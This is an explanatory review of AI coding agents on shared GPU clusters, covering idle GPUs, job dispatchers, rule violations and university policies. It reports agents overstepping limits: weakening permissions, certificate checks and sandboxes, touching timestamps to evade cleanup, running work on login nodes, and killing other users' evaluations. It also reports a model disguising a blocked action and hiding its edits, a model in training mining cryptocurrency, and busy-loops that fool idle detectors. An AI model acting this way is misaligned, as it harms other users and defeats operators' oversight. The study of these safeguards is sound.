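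GPU use also depends on the task. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) plots GPU activity for six runs by GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, one on each of six tasks. Pre-training a model kept all four GPUs busy most consistently, reinforcement learning used them in short bursts, and the agent barely used the single GPU it had for a task on harnesses. *ENPIRE* (2026), in which agents train robots, reports that agents may fail to start the parallel training runs that would fill their GPUs.

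None of these tests had people do the same work for comparison. Zhou and colleagues include researchers at ByteDance, and most of the ComputeWise team work at Salesforce, but both groups measured agents in purpose-built experiments, so neither provides evidence about how agents use GPUs in an AI company's ordinary work.

### Letting a program submit the jobs

One way to avoid idle GPUs is to take the scheduling away from the model. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHALAB*, describe a research system, built at Morgan Stanley, that does this on a Slurm cluster. It divides the work as follows:

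1. A model called the Strategist proposes experiments, based on earlier results.
2. Other models, called Workers, write and test the code, each handling one task at a time.
3. A plain Python program, the Dispatcher, keeps track of the available GPUs and submits the experiments to Slurm.
4. When an experiment ends, the Dispatcher gives the freed GPU to the next task in order of priority.
5. A Worker analyses the result, or tries up to twice to repair an experiment that failed.

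The Dispatcher never calls a language model, so when one job ends and another is ready, it can start the next job without waiting for a model to read the log and decide. GPUs run out of work only when the Strategist and the Workers can't prepare experiments fast enough.

Hogan and colleagues say this can keep a cluster fully utilized around the clock, but they describe the design without reporting measured utilization. Their own budgets suggest a lighter load. In one of their tests, the system could run 50 experiments, each training a model on one GPU for at most 20 minutes, for a total of about 17 GPU-hours. A campaign took about 40 hours on a four-GPU machine, which made 160 GPU-hours available. The 40 hours include early phases with no experiments, and tests and repairs would add to the 17 GPU-hours. Even so, the training runs alone would have used only a small part of the available GPU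 time. Since the system submits separate Slurm jobs, other people could presumably use the GPUs between jobs.

Pakhomov and colleagues tried a similar division of labour on their nine tasks. The agent first wrote a plan that listed the jobs and the early results that would make some of them unnecessary. A program then launched the jobs, stopped those no longer needed, and woke the agent when a result required judgment. Across five models, this removed more than 80% of the extra time agents had taken compared with a careful schedule. However, the researchers had tuned the program on the same nine tasks, and it still depended on the agent's estimates. On one task, the agent underestimated the length of the longest job in every plan, so the program usually started that job too late.

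Eliminating idle time between runs helps the agent's user but may not help anyone else. If a dispatcher prepared the next run while the current one was training, the agent in the 12-hour example could finish its 24 runs in eight hours and return the GPUs four hours early. But if it had an open-ended goal, it would probably keep the GPUs for the full 12 hours and complete 36 runs. People in the queue would wait just as long as when the GPUs were idle a third of the time, and fair-share would charge the lab for the same 96 GPU-hours.

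A dispatcher could also make other people wait longer. With 50 experiments ready, it can submit another job as soon as one ends, whereas an agent that submits one job at a time leaves gaps in which other people's jobs can start. Hogan and colleagues cap each campaign at 50 experiments, which limits how long a dispatcher can keep doing this.

### Detecting and cancelling idle jobs

To detect idle GPUs, an operator runs a program on each node that regularly records GPU activity, then checks the scheduler's records to see whose job holds each GPU. The operator must also decide how little activity counts as idle, and for how long. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), a proposal for managing university research machines, samples GPUs once a minute and counts a node as idle when its GPU utilization stays below 5% for 30 minutes. The proposal uses this rule to measure wasted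 capacity. An operator could also use the rule to warn a job's owner or cancel the job, but it isn't evidence of the thresholds sites use to cancel jobs. FASRC's one-hour limit for interactive sessions is based on input, not GPU activity.

A 30-minute window would cancel the jobs of only some idle agents. In the 12-hour example, no pause lasts longer than ten minutes, so the window would free none of the 32 idle GPU-hours. The agent that waits from midnight to 8 a.m. for approval would lose its job at 12:30 a.m., which would free 60 of the 64 GPU-hours. A five-minute window would also catch the pauses for thinking, but it would cancel jobs that are still downloading a model.

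Cancelling the job is riskier if the agent runs inside it, because cancelling also stops the agent. Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent that restarts without its saved state may repeat actions such as job submissions. A user can reduce this risk by running the agent outside the GPU allocation.

Any utilization threshold is also easy to meet with pointless work. Sheinberg and colleagues inadvertently showed how by testing `nvidia-smi` with an endless loop that did nothing useful. A loop on one SM could register as 100% utilization. The same loop would register as about 1% SM activity and fail a 5% threshold, but a loop on six of the 108 SMs would pass. The human users described earlier, who ran busy-loops to keep their dedicated machines, exploited the same weakness.

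An agent can keep a GPU busy with work of no value without cheating. Pakhomov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, was worth adopting. Early results ruled out eight of them within half an hour of training, but the agent ran all 50 available training jobs to the end. This took 19 hours, compared with four for a careful schedule, and the GPUs were busy 93% of the time. People do something similar. In the 2019 Philly study, which Pakhomov and colleagues cite, successful jobs got to within 0.1% of their best training result with an average of 62% of their GPU time still to go.

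Telling agents to keep the GPUs busy can increase unneeded work. When Pakhomov and colleagues added such an instruction, the time GPUs spent idle while a job was ready to run fell from 5.9% to 0.5%, but unneeded work rose from 21.3% to 26.3%, partly because agents launched more of the available jobs. An operator who looked only at utilization would see an improvement. To tell needed work from unneeded work, the operator would have to know what question the user is trying to answer, which a cluster's monitoring software doesn't record.

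Nobody appears to have reported an agent running pointless computation to get past an idle-GPU threshold. The unneeded runs in ComputeWise were real experiments from the task files, and the agents faced no threshold. The closest behavior involves storage. Many clusters automatically delete files that nobody has used for a while, and Zheng and colleagues saw agents at Harvard update the timestamps on large numbers of files to prevent this. The updates made unused files look active, just as pointless computation would make an unused GPU look active.

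## Do agents keep to limits and leave other people's jobs alone?

Agents on shared clusters mostly stay within the limits that software enforces, largely because they have no choice. They have been worse at following written rules. Agents have broken such rules at Harvard and University College Dublin, and an early version of one model shut down other people's evaluations inside Anthropic. Few of these cases include a rate of rule-breaking, so they don't show whether agents break rules more often than people do.

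An agent might break a rule because nobody told it the rule, because the rule kept it from finishing a task, or because it disregarded a rule that it had read and could state. The cluster operator's remedy depends on the cause. If agents don't know the rules, giving them a file of site rules should fix most of the problem. If they break rules to finish tasks, breaches should mostly follow obstacles such as a long queue or a refused permission, and removing the obstacle might help. If they disregard rules that they acknowledge, the operator probably has to enforce those rules in software. The last two causes can overlap, since an agent may disregard a rule in order to finish.

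### Limits that software enforces

Zheng and colleagues report no case at Harvard of an agent exceeding a quota, raising its own priority or displacing a colleague's job. But they don't report how often Slurm refused agents' requests, which would show how often agents tried to do these things.

Agents at Harvard did try to get around other technical barriers. When a command failed because of a missing permission, security certificate or package, some agents weakened a safeguard instead of fixing the cause. They opened files to every user on the system, turned off certificate checks, tried rerunning commands with administrator rights, or loosened their own sandbox, the restricted environment in which a harness runs an agent's commands. Ordinary users don't have administrator rights on a shared cluster, so those retries presumably failed. But users can change permissions on their own files,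 so an agent can open a file to everyone. Any other account that can reach the file can then change it. Zheng and colleagues don't say how often any of this happened. The agents acted after something had blocked them, which is consistent with pressure to finish the task.

A technical limit also depends on the software that enforces it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, describes early versions that obtained credentials Anthropic had withheld and edited files they had no permission to edit. In some cases, they did so despite an explicit warning in the harness not to work around the obstacle. Anthropic gave only a limited set of partners access to the model, so most cluster users weren't running it.

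Account limits also work only if each agent uses its own user's account. Agents sometimes put passwords and access keys into commands or logs that other users of a login node can read. In about three weeks, Zheng and colleagues counted 127 exposed API keys, which give access to online services. They don't report anyone misusing the keys.

### Written rules at Harvard

Zheng and colleagues saw agents break or sidestep the cluster's rules in several ways. Some of these breaches are easier to put down to ignorance than others:

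| What agents did | Likely cost to other people | Could ignorance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran computation on login nodes | Slows everyone who is editing files or submitting jobs | Yes, an agent may run a program wherever it happens to be |
| Ran production work on test partitions | Delays people who are testing code | Yes, but so could a search for the shortest queue |
| Kept temporary files in a folder that uses the machine's memory | Leaves less memory for other programs | Yes |
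| Updated files' timestamps to prevent automatic cleanup | Keeps shared storage full | Probably not |
| Started a server that was open to the internet without a password | Gives outsiders a way into the cluster | Yes |

The paper gives no rates for these behaviors, and its figure for agents' use of the test partition includes legitimate tests. It also gives no count of how often people at Harvard did the same things. People certainly do some of them, since Glasgow's administrators regularly deleted processes that slowed their login node. The Harvard team could probably compare agents and people on at least that rule, using its login-node records.

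The timestamp updates are the hardest to explain by ignorance. An agent that makes them to prevent cleanup must have some information about how the cleanup works, but that information may have come from the user. A researcher who spent a week downloading a dataset might tell her agent to keep the files from being deleted, and might pass on a trick she learned from a labmate. In that case, she is the one disregarding the rule, and the agent is following her instructions.

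The Harvard data can't settle such questions, because Zheng and colleagues recorded the commands agents ran but not the conversations that led to them. They conclude that agents can "optimize aggressively for task completion" in ways that violate a shared cluster's assumptions. That is a reasonable reading of the commands, but an agent that had never seen the site's rules could have run the same ones. Zheng and colleagues themselves suggest that ignorance explains the open server. In their account, a user asks an agent to "serve the results", and the agent, not recognizing the security problem, starts a web page that other machines can reach.

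Comparing users could separate the explanations, because some users' agents load a file of site rules at the start of each session and others don't. If agents with the file rarely ran computation on login nodes and the others often did, ignorance of the rules would be the main cause. If both groups did it equally often, and mostly when the queue was long, pressure to finish would be the more likely cause.

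### One agent for ten weeks in Dublin

The Dublin case is more informative about causes because the researchers wrote the agent's instructions themselves. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Aon Safdar and Mohamed Saadeldin describe giving a single language-model agent the open-ended problem of improving an unusual type of image-recognition model. The agent chose the experiments, wrote the code, submitted the jobs to a shared Slurm cluster and interpreted the results. Over about ten weeks it submitted about 150 training jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. During active periods, the researchers spent an hour or two a day watching for problems.

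The cluster limited how many GPUs one user could hold. The agent's jobs used one GPU each in the early phases and two each in the last, when the limit prevented them from using more. Over the ten weeks the agent averaged about 1.4 GPUs, and Safdar and Saadeldin report no attempt to exceed the limit. But they had told the agent to run only one experiment at a time, so it had little occasion to try. It also submitted only about two jobs a day, while the average agent user at Harvard submitted hundreds.

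The written instructions also banned training on the login node, but early in the project the agent tried it anyway. The paper reports "one observed violation" in one place and two attempts in another. One of the attempts may have failed before any training began, but the researchers don't explain the difference. They then installed a wrapper script that intercepts training commands and rejects any that don't come from inside a Slurm job.

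Safdar and Saadeldin describe the problem as fixed, but they don't say whether the agent kept trying to break the rule. Once the script was in place, another attempt would have produced an error message instead of a violation. A count of rejected commands would show whether the agent had started to follow the rule or was only being blocked by the script.

The agent probably knew about the ban, because it was in its instructions. It is also unlikely to have lost track of the ban in a very long session. The project's research log eventually outgrew the amount of text that the agent could use effectively, but the login-node attempts came early, when the log was short. Pressure to finish is a plausible explanation, because waiting in the queue was often the longest part of an experiment and a program on the login node starts at once. The researchers don't report what the agent wrote before its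 attempts, so there is no evidence that it acknowledged the ban and went ahead anyway.

It may also have been a simple lapse. Late in the project, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of design, then proposed another small change to the existing one. It had no obvious benefit from not following its own advice. An agent that does this could also fail to apply a rule in its instructions when it matters. For an operator, a lapse has the same practical effect as disregard, because another written reminder may not prevent the next one.

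Another of the Dublin rules worked better. During the first phase, the researchers told the agent to end its turn as soon as it had submitted a job, which means that it stopped working and gave up control. A small program watched the job's log file and prompted the agent again when the job was over. The researchers had several reasons for this:

- Polling the scheduler used up tokens, the units of text that a model processes, on waiting instead of on research.
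- The agent sometimes mistook a queued job for a running one and then drew conclusions from results that didn't exist.
- At first, the agent sometimes treated its work as done once it had submitted a job and never read the result. The automatic prompt brought it back to the task.

The rule also helps other people on the cluster, although none of these reasons concerns them. The Dublin agent didn't need to query Slurm while it waited, because the program that woke it read a file instead. It is unusual for the cheapest behavior for an agent's user to also be the most considerate to others.

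Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that many habits a human researcher would follow without being told, such as staying off the login node, had to be written into the agent's instructions or built into software. Changing the instructions fixed most of the failures they met, but the login-node ban was already in the instructions and needed software as well. These findings come from one agent working on one problem, and no person did the same work for comparison.

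### Jobs and files that belong to other people

On a Slurm cluster, an ordinary user can cancel only her own jobs, and so can her agent. Linux similarly lets her stop only her own programs. These permissions protect colleagues' running jobs much more reliably than courtesy does, and Zheng and colleagues don't report any agent cancelling another person's job. They did count commands that delete or stop things:

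| Type of command | Uses by agents | Per agent user | Uses by people | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced file deletion | 23,655 | 100.7 | 5,458 | 17.8 |
| Stopping a program | 5,612 | 40.1 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Discarding code changes or untracked files | 1,726 | 8.3 | 141 | 4.5 |

The averages cover only users who ran that type of command at least once. Agents ran far more of these commands than people did, but they also ran more of almost everything. They ran commands overall at about 21 times the rate of people and forced deletions at less than six times the rate, so deletion may not be a larger share of an agent's work than of a person's. Most of the commands presumably cleaned up the agent's own files and programs.

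The gap between agents and people in how often they stop programs is probably exaggerated, because software that watches the process list doesn't record many of the times a person stops one. People often press Ctrl-C, which isn't a separate command, and when they type `kill`, the shell usually carries it out without starting a new process. When an agent runs `kill` through a harness, the harness often starts a new shell, with the whole command visible in the process list.

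Permissions don't protect files that a lab has deliberately opened to all its members. At Harvard, 44,073 jobs, or about 0.6% of the total, ran from a directory that other users' jobs also ran from. A Slurm job reads most files only when it needs them, so an agent that edits a training script in such a directory can change what a labmate's waiting job will do. The labmate may then get a wrong result without seeing an error.

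Deleting from a shared directory is riskier still. Scripts often store the name of the folder to delete in a variable. If nobody has set the variable, the command targets the top of the whole file system instead. Zheng and colleagues found that this happened in 3.5% of the uses of one such command. Most Linux systems refuse to delete everything from the top, and permissions protect other people's private files, but a similar mistake one level down could remove a lab's shared data. This kind of error happens because the agent misjudges how much its command affects, and it has little to do with the site's rules or the agent's motives.

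Agents can also slow down other people's jobs without touching them. When an agent looks for a file, it often searches an entire directory tree. The storage system may have to handle two requests for each file, so a search through 200,000 files can generate about 400,000 requests. The same server also handles requests from everyone else's jobs to open their data. Per user, agents at Harvard walked through directory trees about 7.9 times as often as people and searched file contents about 6.7 times as often.

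Storage quotas limit how much data people keep but usually not how often they search it, so an agent can search a shared file system heavily without breaking a limit or a written rule. A cap on requests would be difficult to set, because one low enough to stop an agent's search might also slow a large legitimate job. An agent that hits the cap might also retry and add to the load. Zheng and colleagues warn that a single agent could slow every other user of a file system, but they don't report a measured slowdown.

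### The evaluations that an early Mythos Preview ended

The clearest case of a model interfering with other people's work happened at Anthropic, which describes it in the April 2026 card. A researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation on a server because it was no longer producing useful results. The model did this in a way that ended all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

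Anthropic calls the evaluations costly but doesn't say how many the model ended, how much computing time people lost, or whether the server was part of a GPU cluster. The server's permissions must have let the model end other people's evaluations. On a typical Slurm cluster, the same command would have affected only the user's own jobs.

Carelessness about what the command would stop seems the most likely cause. The warnings rule out ignorance of the rule, but the model may have misjudged the command's effect. For example, a command that ends everything with a matching name would stop the right evaluation along with every other one whose name matched. Pressure to finish doesn't explain much, because ending one evaluation is simple and Anthropic doesn't mention any obstacle. Anthropic also doesn't report that the model recognized that other people would lose their work. The company calls the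 action "reckless", a word it uses when a model appears to ignore a stated or common-sense safety constraint, but it says the word generally doesn't imply anything about the model's reasoning.

Other incidents in the card are much better evidence of knowing disregard. In one, an automatic safety check in Claude Code blocked an early version of the model from starting a program with extra privileges. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the attempt and tried again, until a further check stopped it. In another, a model found a way to edit files without permission and kept its changes out of the project's history. Anthropic examined the models' internal activity during episodes of concealment and found patterns that it associates with deception and avoiding suspicion. These incidents didn't involve a job queue, but they show that a model can acknowledge a restriction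 as valid and still try to get past it.

Anthropic found such concealment in less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing of the early versions. Across the company's internal use, there were a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds. Anthropic thinks the models were trying to complete their users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of their own. If so, the usual motive was pressure to finish the task, even when the model disregarded a rule it had acknowledged.

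### What changed in later models

Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times with these incidents in mind. It says nearly all the significant incidents involved earlier versions, and it hasn't seen the final version behave as badly or try to deceive people in the same way. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Anthropic advised its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse, which would include a server running other people's long jobs.

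Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers a model that came out three months later. While monitoring its internal use of the model, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic again says that the model was trying to complete the user's task. It found no malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight, and the card's summary doesn't mention the model ending other people's jobs.

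This looks better than the April account, but the figures can't show a trend because the earlier rate covers concealment as a share of interactions, while the later one covers several kinds of circumvention as a share of completions. A low rate per completion can also mean a higher rate per session. If a completion is one response from the model and a long session contains 500 of them, a rate just under 0.01% could mean an attempt in up to 5% of such sessions. The share could be far lower, particularly if the attempts cluster in a few sessions.

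Anthropic also explains in the April card why it didn't find the problem sooner. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. The company says it has since improved the tests somewhat and added new ones, but that such behavior is still hard to evaluate fully outside real use. An agent on a shared cluster works in this kind of setting, sometimes for days.

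### GPUs diverted to cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a different kind of misuse, in which a model in training used GPUs for work that nobody had requested. The paper covers the development of ROME, a model trained to act as an agent through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Early one morning, a firewall at Alibaba Cloud, where the training servers ran, flagged a burst of security violations. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

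The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred irregularly over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with records of the model's activity. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model used tools and ran code, and the logs showed that the model had started the actions that caused it. They report that the model diverted GPU capacity from training to mining and, in a separate incident, opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

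*Let It Flow* doesn't report how many GPUs the mining used or for how long. The GPUs were part of the model's own training run, so this isn't an example of an agent taking hardware from another user. The model was also still in training, so it may have behaved quite differently from a finished product.

None of the three explanations fits the case well. A missing rule might explain why the model didn't avoid mining, but not why it started. Pressure to finish doesn't explain the mining, since the tasks didn't require it. The researchers quote no reasoning that would show the model knowingly disregarded limits. They call the behavior an "instrumental" side effect of training with tools, but don't identify which rewards, if any, led to it.

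Monitoring for idle GPUs probably wouldn't catch cryptocurrency mining on a shared cluster, because mining keeps the GPU busy. In the ROME case, the mining was detected through its network traffic.

### What research benchmarks leave out

RE-Bench and MLE-bench test how well agents do machine-learning research and engineering. If each agent has a machine to itself, the results can't show how it treats other people. A command that ends every job on the machine ends only the agent's own jobs, and running heavy computation in the wrong place doesn't slow anyone else down. The agent's score doesn't depend on whether it would have shared the machine considerately. Safdar and Saadeldin add that benchmarks such as MLE-bench score an agent on its result within hours, so they miss behavior that appears only over weeks.

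Newer tests from 2026, such as ComputeWise, Athanor and Singularity-Bench, have the same gap, because their agents had no colleagues to displace.

Tests can also miss rare behavior. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. ComputeWise had 148 runs. If none of them had contained a given type of breach, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2%. That would be a high rate on a cluster where hundreds of people use agents every day.

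A benchmark could test this more directly by recreating the Anthropic incident. The tester would fill a server with 20 evaluations under different users' names, give the agent permission to end any of them, and ask it to end one. The number still running afterwards would measure how carefully the agent had limited its command. Repeating the test with and without a written warning would help separate ignorance from carelessness, and adding an obstacle to the task would show the effect of pressure.

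How agents respond to preemption also needs testing. Zheng and colleagues didn't study this, and Safdar and Saadeldin don't report any preempted jobs. A well-behaved agent would save its progress and wait its turn. An agent that mistook the preemption for a crash might change working code or resubmit the job many times.

An agent might also look for a class of job that nobody can displace. On the Chicago cluster, it could legitimately choose the protected tier. If it chose the interactive tier, which Chicago reserves for people at a terminal, it could break a written rule and disadvantage a colleague without exceeding any hard limit.

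Operators may already have the data to see how agents respond when their jobs are preempted. Slurm's accounting records mark preempted jobs, and Harvard's monitoring can link many commands on the login nodes to an agent or a person. Combining the two would show what agents and people each did after a preemption.

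## What cluster operators allow, and how they enforce it

Operators disagree about how much freedom an agent should have on a shared cluster. The University of Arizona forbids agents to submit jobs without their users' approval. Purdue applies its existing rules for people to agents. The University of Southern California (USC) installs software that checks an agent's actions before they run. Zheng and colleagues want operators to treat agents as a distinct kind of user, which no operator appears to have done yet. All of these operators are universities or public laboratories, and no AI company seems to have published similar rules for its own cluster.

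### Arizona: a person approves each action

The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* bars agents from submitting or changing jobs, or running system commands, "without explicit user approval of the actions being performed". The university's longer *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans any workflow in which an agent keeps acting towards a user's goal without approval for each action. One of its examples is an agent that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and repeats, which would cover the agent described earlier that searches for the best learning rate. Agents may still edit code under supervision and run commands that the user has reviewed. Neither page is dated.

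The University of Arizona justifies the ban by saying that agents may behave unpredictably, get around safeguards, or act in ways that are hard to observe or reconstruct. An approval step lets the user see a runaway loop of submissions before it reaches Slurm. It also restores some of the effort that used to limit how many jobs people submitted. Arizona doesn't count safeguards that exist only in a prompt as human oversight.

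The work of approving an agent's actions depends on which actions need approval. Agents on Harvard's cluster issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, according to Zheng and colleagues. Approving every command at that rate would mean about 212 decisions an hour. NERSC warns that people asked to approve too many routine actions stop paying attention to the requests. Approving only job submissions would be much easier, since an agent that resubmitted at the Harvard median of every 16.3 minutes would need approval fewer than four times an hour. Arizona's wording covers both submissions and ordinary commands.

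The rule also prevents an agent that finishes an experiment at midnight from submitting the next one until its user wakes up. Arizona presumably intends this, but unattended work is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a ban would be hard to enforce because agents use the same shell, file system and scheduler commands as people. Their study is partly evidence against this, since it identified many agents from login-node records. But those records show that a harness ran `sbatch`, not whether the user approved it. Arizona could therefore detect many agents but not tell which were breaking its rule.

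Arizona deals with this uncertainty by letting staff stop any activity that looks like an unsupervised agent, even before they know what the user intended. Staff could kill a person's own submission script by mistake. The university doesn't report how often they have used this power.

### Purdue: the same rules as for people

Purdue's research computing centre, RCAC, holds users accountable for everything an agent does under their accounts, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* requires agents to run any substantial computation through Slurm, with an explicit time limit. Staff may stop a disruptive agent without notice, like any other disruptive workload.

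*Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026), a talk by an AI scientist at RCAC, makes the best case for this approach. Lentner's working hypothesis is that agents are "mostly harmless" if operators give them the right context. He argues that agents make familiar mistakes happen faster but no bigger, and that a well-run cluster already limits the damage. For example, compute budgets and job-count limits cap the resources a runaway agent can use. With limits like these, operators don't have to work out whether a person or an agent typed a command, or keep up with every new harness.

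However, the speed of an agent's requests can itself cause harm. A scheduler can easily answer 10,000 status checks spread over a month but may struggle if they arrive within a minute, and most of the limits described earlier count jobs or hardware instead of requests. Holding users accountable also works only after the harm is done. Purdue's RCAC therefore advises users not to let an agent submit jobs unattended, which is close to Arizona's rule but not binding.

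Purdue supplies the context in files on each cluster that describe its partitions, storage, software and policies. According to RCAC's *Shared Context*, whose setup steps RCAC checked in October 2026, no harness reads these files on its own. Each user has to connect them once per cluster, or their agents start without them. In his talk, however, Lentner describes every agent on the cluster as inheriting the files.

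RCAC also used to publish permission settings for five harnesses and described them as enforced on its clusters. According to RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, it withdrew them after testing because users install and configure their own harnesses, which a system-wide file doesn't reliably control. The etiquette page still mentions the settings, so that part appears to be out of date.

### USC: checks built into the harness

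USC's computing centre still uses the kind of system-wide settings that Purdue dropped. USC CARC installs them on the login and compute nodes of its two clusters, where they take effect whenever a user starts Claude Code or Codex. The description, last updated on July 16, 2026, sets out three layers:

1. The model reads a file of cluster rules at the start of every session. The file covers storage quotas, the difference between login and compute nodes, and how to check an account and partition before submitting a job.
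2. Fixed permission rules allow some actions, forbid others and make the agent ask before the rest. For example, an agent can't read the user's private login keys. Ordinary users can't edit these rules, and USC has turned off the mode that skips approval.
3. A script called `precheck.sh` runs before each shell or file action. It examines the command or path, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, and writes its answer to a log.

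If a researcher on a USC login node asks an agent to train a model on one GPU, the agent may first try to start the training there with `torchrun`, a common launcher for training programs. The script blocks the command and returns a message instructing the agent to move the work into a Slurm allocation.

The agent then writes a job script, using the rules file to see how to check the account and partition. When it proposes `sbatch train.sh`, the harness pauses and shows the researcher the script. She notices that it requests eight GPUs instead of one and refuses. The agent corrects the number, she approves the new version, and the job enters the queue. Slurm then applies the same limits and priority as if she had typed the command. The live check covers actions the agent proposes, so it presumably doesn't examine each command again as the job runs.

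This design requires far fewer approvals than Arizona's wording would. An agent can edit files and run routine commands without approval, but it needs one confirmation to run a plain Python script on a login node. USC also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's project directory, even if the user's account has permission to run them, which would help with the shared-directory risk described earlier.

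USC first tested the live check with an automated program, which sent it hundreds of invented actions without carrying them out and confirmed that it allowed, blocked or asked about each one as intended. During a maintenance window, staff then put the agents through more than 60 real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules in response. USC doesn't report how many mistakes the check made before or after those adjustments, or describe a later test on scenarios that staff hadn't used to adjust the rules, so the tests don't provide an error rate for ordinary use.

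The main weakness, which led Purdue to withdraw its settings, is that users can bypass a site's settings by installing their own software. USC CARC acknowledges that a user can still install a separate copy of Codex, and that a hard boundary for the whole cluster would also need network and credential controls. The University of Utah's coding-agent modules come with cluster instructions and some safeguards, but editor extensions that users install themselves don't use the site's instructions, according to slides from its computing centre, CHPC.

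Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent can also produce a forbidden effect without typing the command that a filter looks for, for example by using a script. They recommend placing checks in the operating system instead, using tools such as Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can use. The restriction also covers any programs it starts, so it would still apply if an agent put a deletion inside a script. It is hard to make such limits strict enough to be useful without blocking legitimate research.

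### The Harvard proposal: agents as their own kind of user

Zheng and colleagues want clusters to recognize agents as "first-class principals", meaning users with their own identity and with interfaces and policies designed for how they work. In return, agents would take into account the cluster's rules and the burden they place on other users. Zheng and colleagues reject a ban because they think it would give up the benefits of agents, and they reject treating agents as ordinary users because they think the problems would grow as more people adopt them.

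One proposal is to give trial jobs priority. Today, a two-minute test may wait behind day-long training runs and hold up the whole project. To keep agents from passing off production work as trials, the scheduler would have to identify real trials, limit their length and resources, and withdraw the priority from anyone who misused it.

Limits alone could prevent much of the abuse. Suppose each user may run 20 priority trials a day, each lasting at most five minutes. An agent that split a 12-hour training run into 144 five-minute pieces could run only 100 minutes of it a day at priority, so submitting the run normally would usually be faster. The cap would also slow a legitimate search with 200 short trials, because 180 of them would have to wait at normal priority.

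Other proposals would have clusters describe the memory and speed of each GPU model, so an agent would know when an older GPU is good enough, or let agents run short performance tests before choosing. Clusters could also manage the agents themselves as jobs that the cluster can suspend, move and resume during maintenance. Zheng and colleagues present all of these as research questions and didn't test any of them.

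Treating agents separately has much the same problem as banning them, because the operator still has to know which actions come from an agent. A user who expected tighter limits for agents might hide that she is running one. The proposal therefore probably works best if recognized agents get benefits, such as quick trials, as well as restrictions.

### Where agents may run

Clemson University and Harvard's Kempner Institute require users to start coding agents inside a Slurm allocation on a compute node and forbid running them on login nodes. The example in Clemson's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* reserves four processor cores and 8 GB of memory for two hours, with no GPU. Stanford's *AI coding agents* only recommends against using login nodes and suggests an interactive session for anything more than light processes.

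Other sites let agents run on login nodes but not do heavy work there. NERSC says users can usually launch an agent from a login node and let it run small programs. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US atmospheric research centre NSF NCAR, allows editing, small scripts and short builds. Purdue also allows agents on login nodes but recommends running them on the user's own machine and connecting to the cluster from there.

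Clemson's rule protects the limited capacity of login nodes. A draft of the LUMI guide estimates that with 100 people active on one of that supercomputer's login nodes, each has roughly one core and 10 GB of memory. An agent that kept four cores busy would use four people's share. But an agent moved to a compute node holds an allocation while it waits for the model to respond or for its user to approve a command, and any GPUs in that allocation sit idle.

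A small allocation without GPUs solves most of this problem. The Harvard figures imply roughly 314 agent users. If each held four cores and 16 GB of memory day and night, together they would take up about 1% of the cluster's cores and 0.5% of its memory. An approval request left unanswered for eight hours would waste 32 core-hours but no GPU time.

The agent still has to queue for each GPU run, and its user may be charged more. In the earlier example of ten short attempts, Arizona State's formula charged about 118 core-hours for one long GPU allocation and 82 for ten separate jobs. A four-core, 16 GB allocation for the agent over the full 5 hours 45 minutes adds 46, bringing the total to 128. The user would therefore be charged more for the arrangement that leaves fewer GPUs idle. The Kempner Institute's example avoids the charge for the agent by running it on a test partition, where Harvard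 doesn't charge for use.

Short allocations are also a poor fit for long agent sessions. The agent processes that Zheng and colleagues observed had a median age of 7.5 days, compared with 3.6 days for people's processes, although a process can stay open while idle. The Kempner Institute's example allocation ends after two hours. Users can then reopen the saved conversation in a new job, and the institute recommends a batch job for long, unattended work.

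In *AI Agents on HPC*, Aalto University in Finland asks people to connect their coding tools to a separate login server. If agents overload that server, people who use the main one should be able to keep working.

Running an agent on a laptop keeps its processes off the cluster, but it can also bypass the cluster's safeguards. NERSC has begun to deploy system-wide protections against troublesome agent behavior. According to NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter*, these protections don't apply when an agent on the user's own machine sends commands over a remote connection, because the commands appear to come from the user. Purdue recommends this kind of connection, which is consistent with its relying mainly on limits that apply to every account.

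The published LUMI guide allows users to run agents on their own workstation or on LUMI itself. It treats letting an agent on a third-party system access LUMI as sharing credentials, which the terms of use prohibit.

### Scheduler controls for each problem

Operators can control much of what agents do through the scheduler, without having to identify them. Some of these controls are already in use, while others are still proposals:

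| Problem | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the queue | A cap on submitted jobs | In use for all users at some sites |
| Flooding by one large search | A job array with a throttle | In use, but usually the submitter's choice |
| Constant status checks | A limit on queries per user | Optional in Slurm, but none of these sites reports using it for agents |
| Constant status checks | A notice when a job ends | NCAR offers a command that waits, and the Harvard team proposes a wider service |
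| Forgotten jobs | A short time limit | In use, often as a request to users |
| Agents and people sharing the same limits | A separate account or QOS for agents | Proposed |

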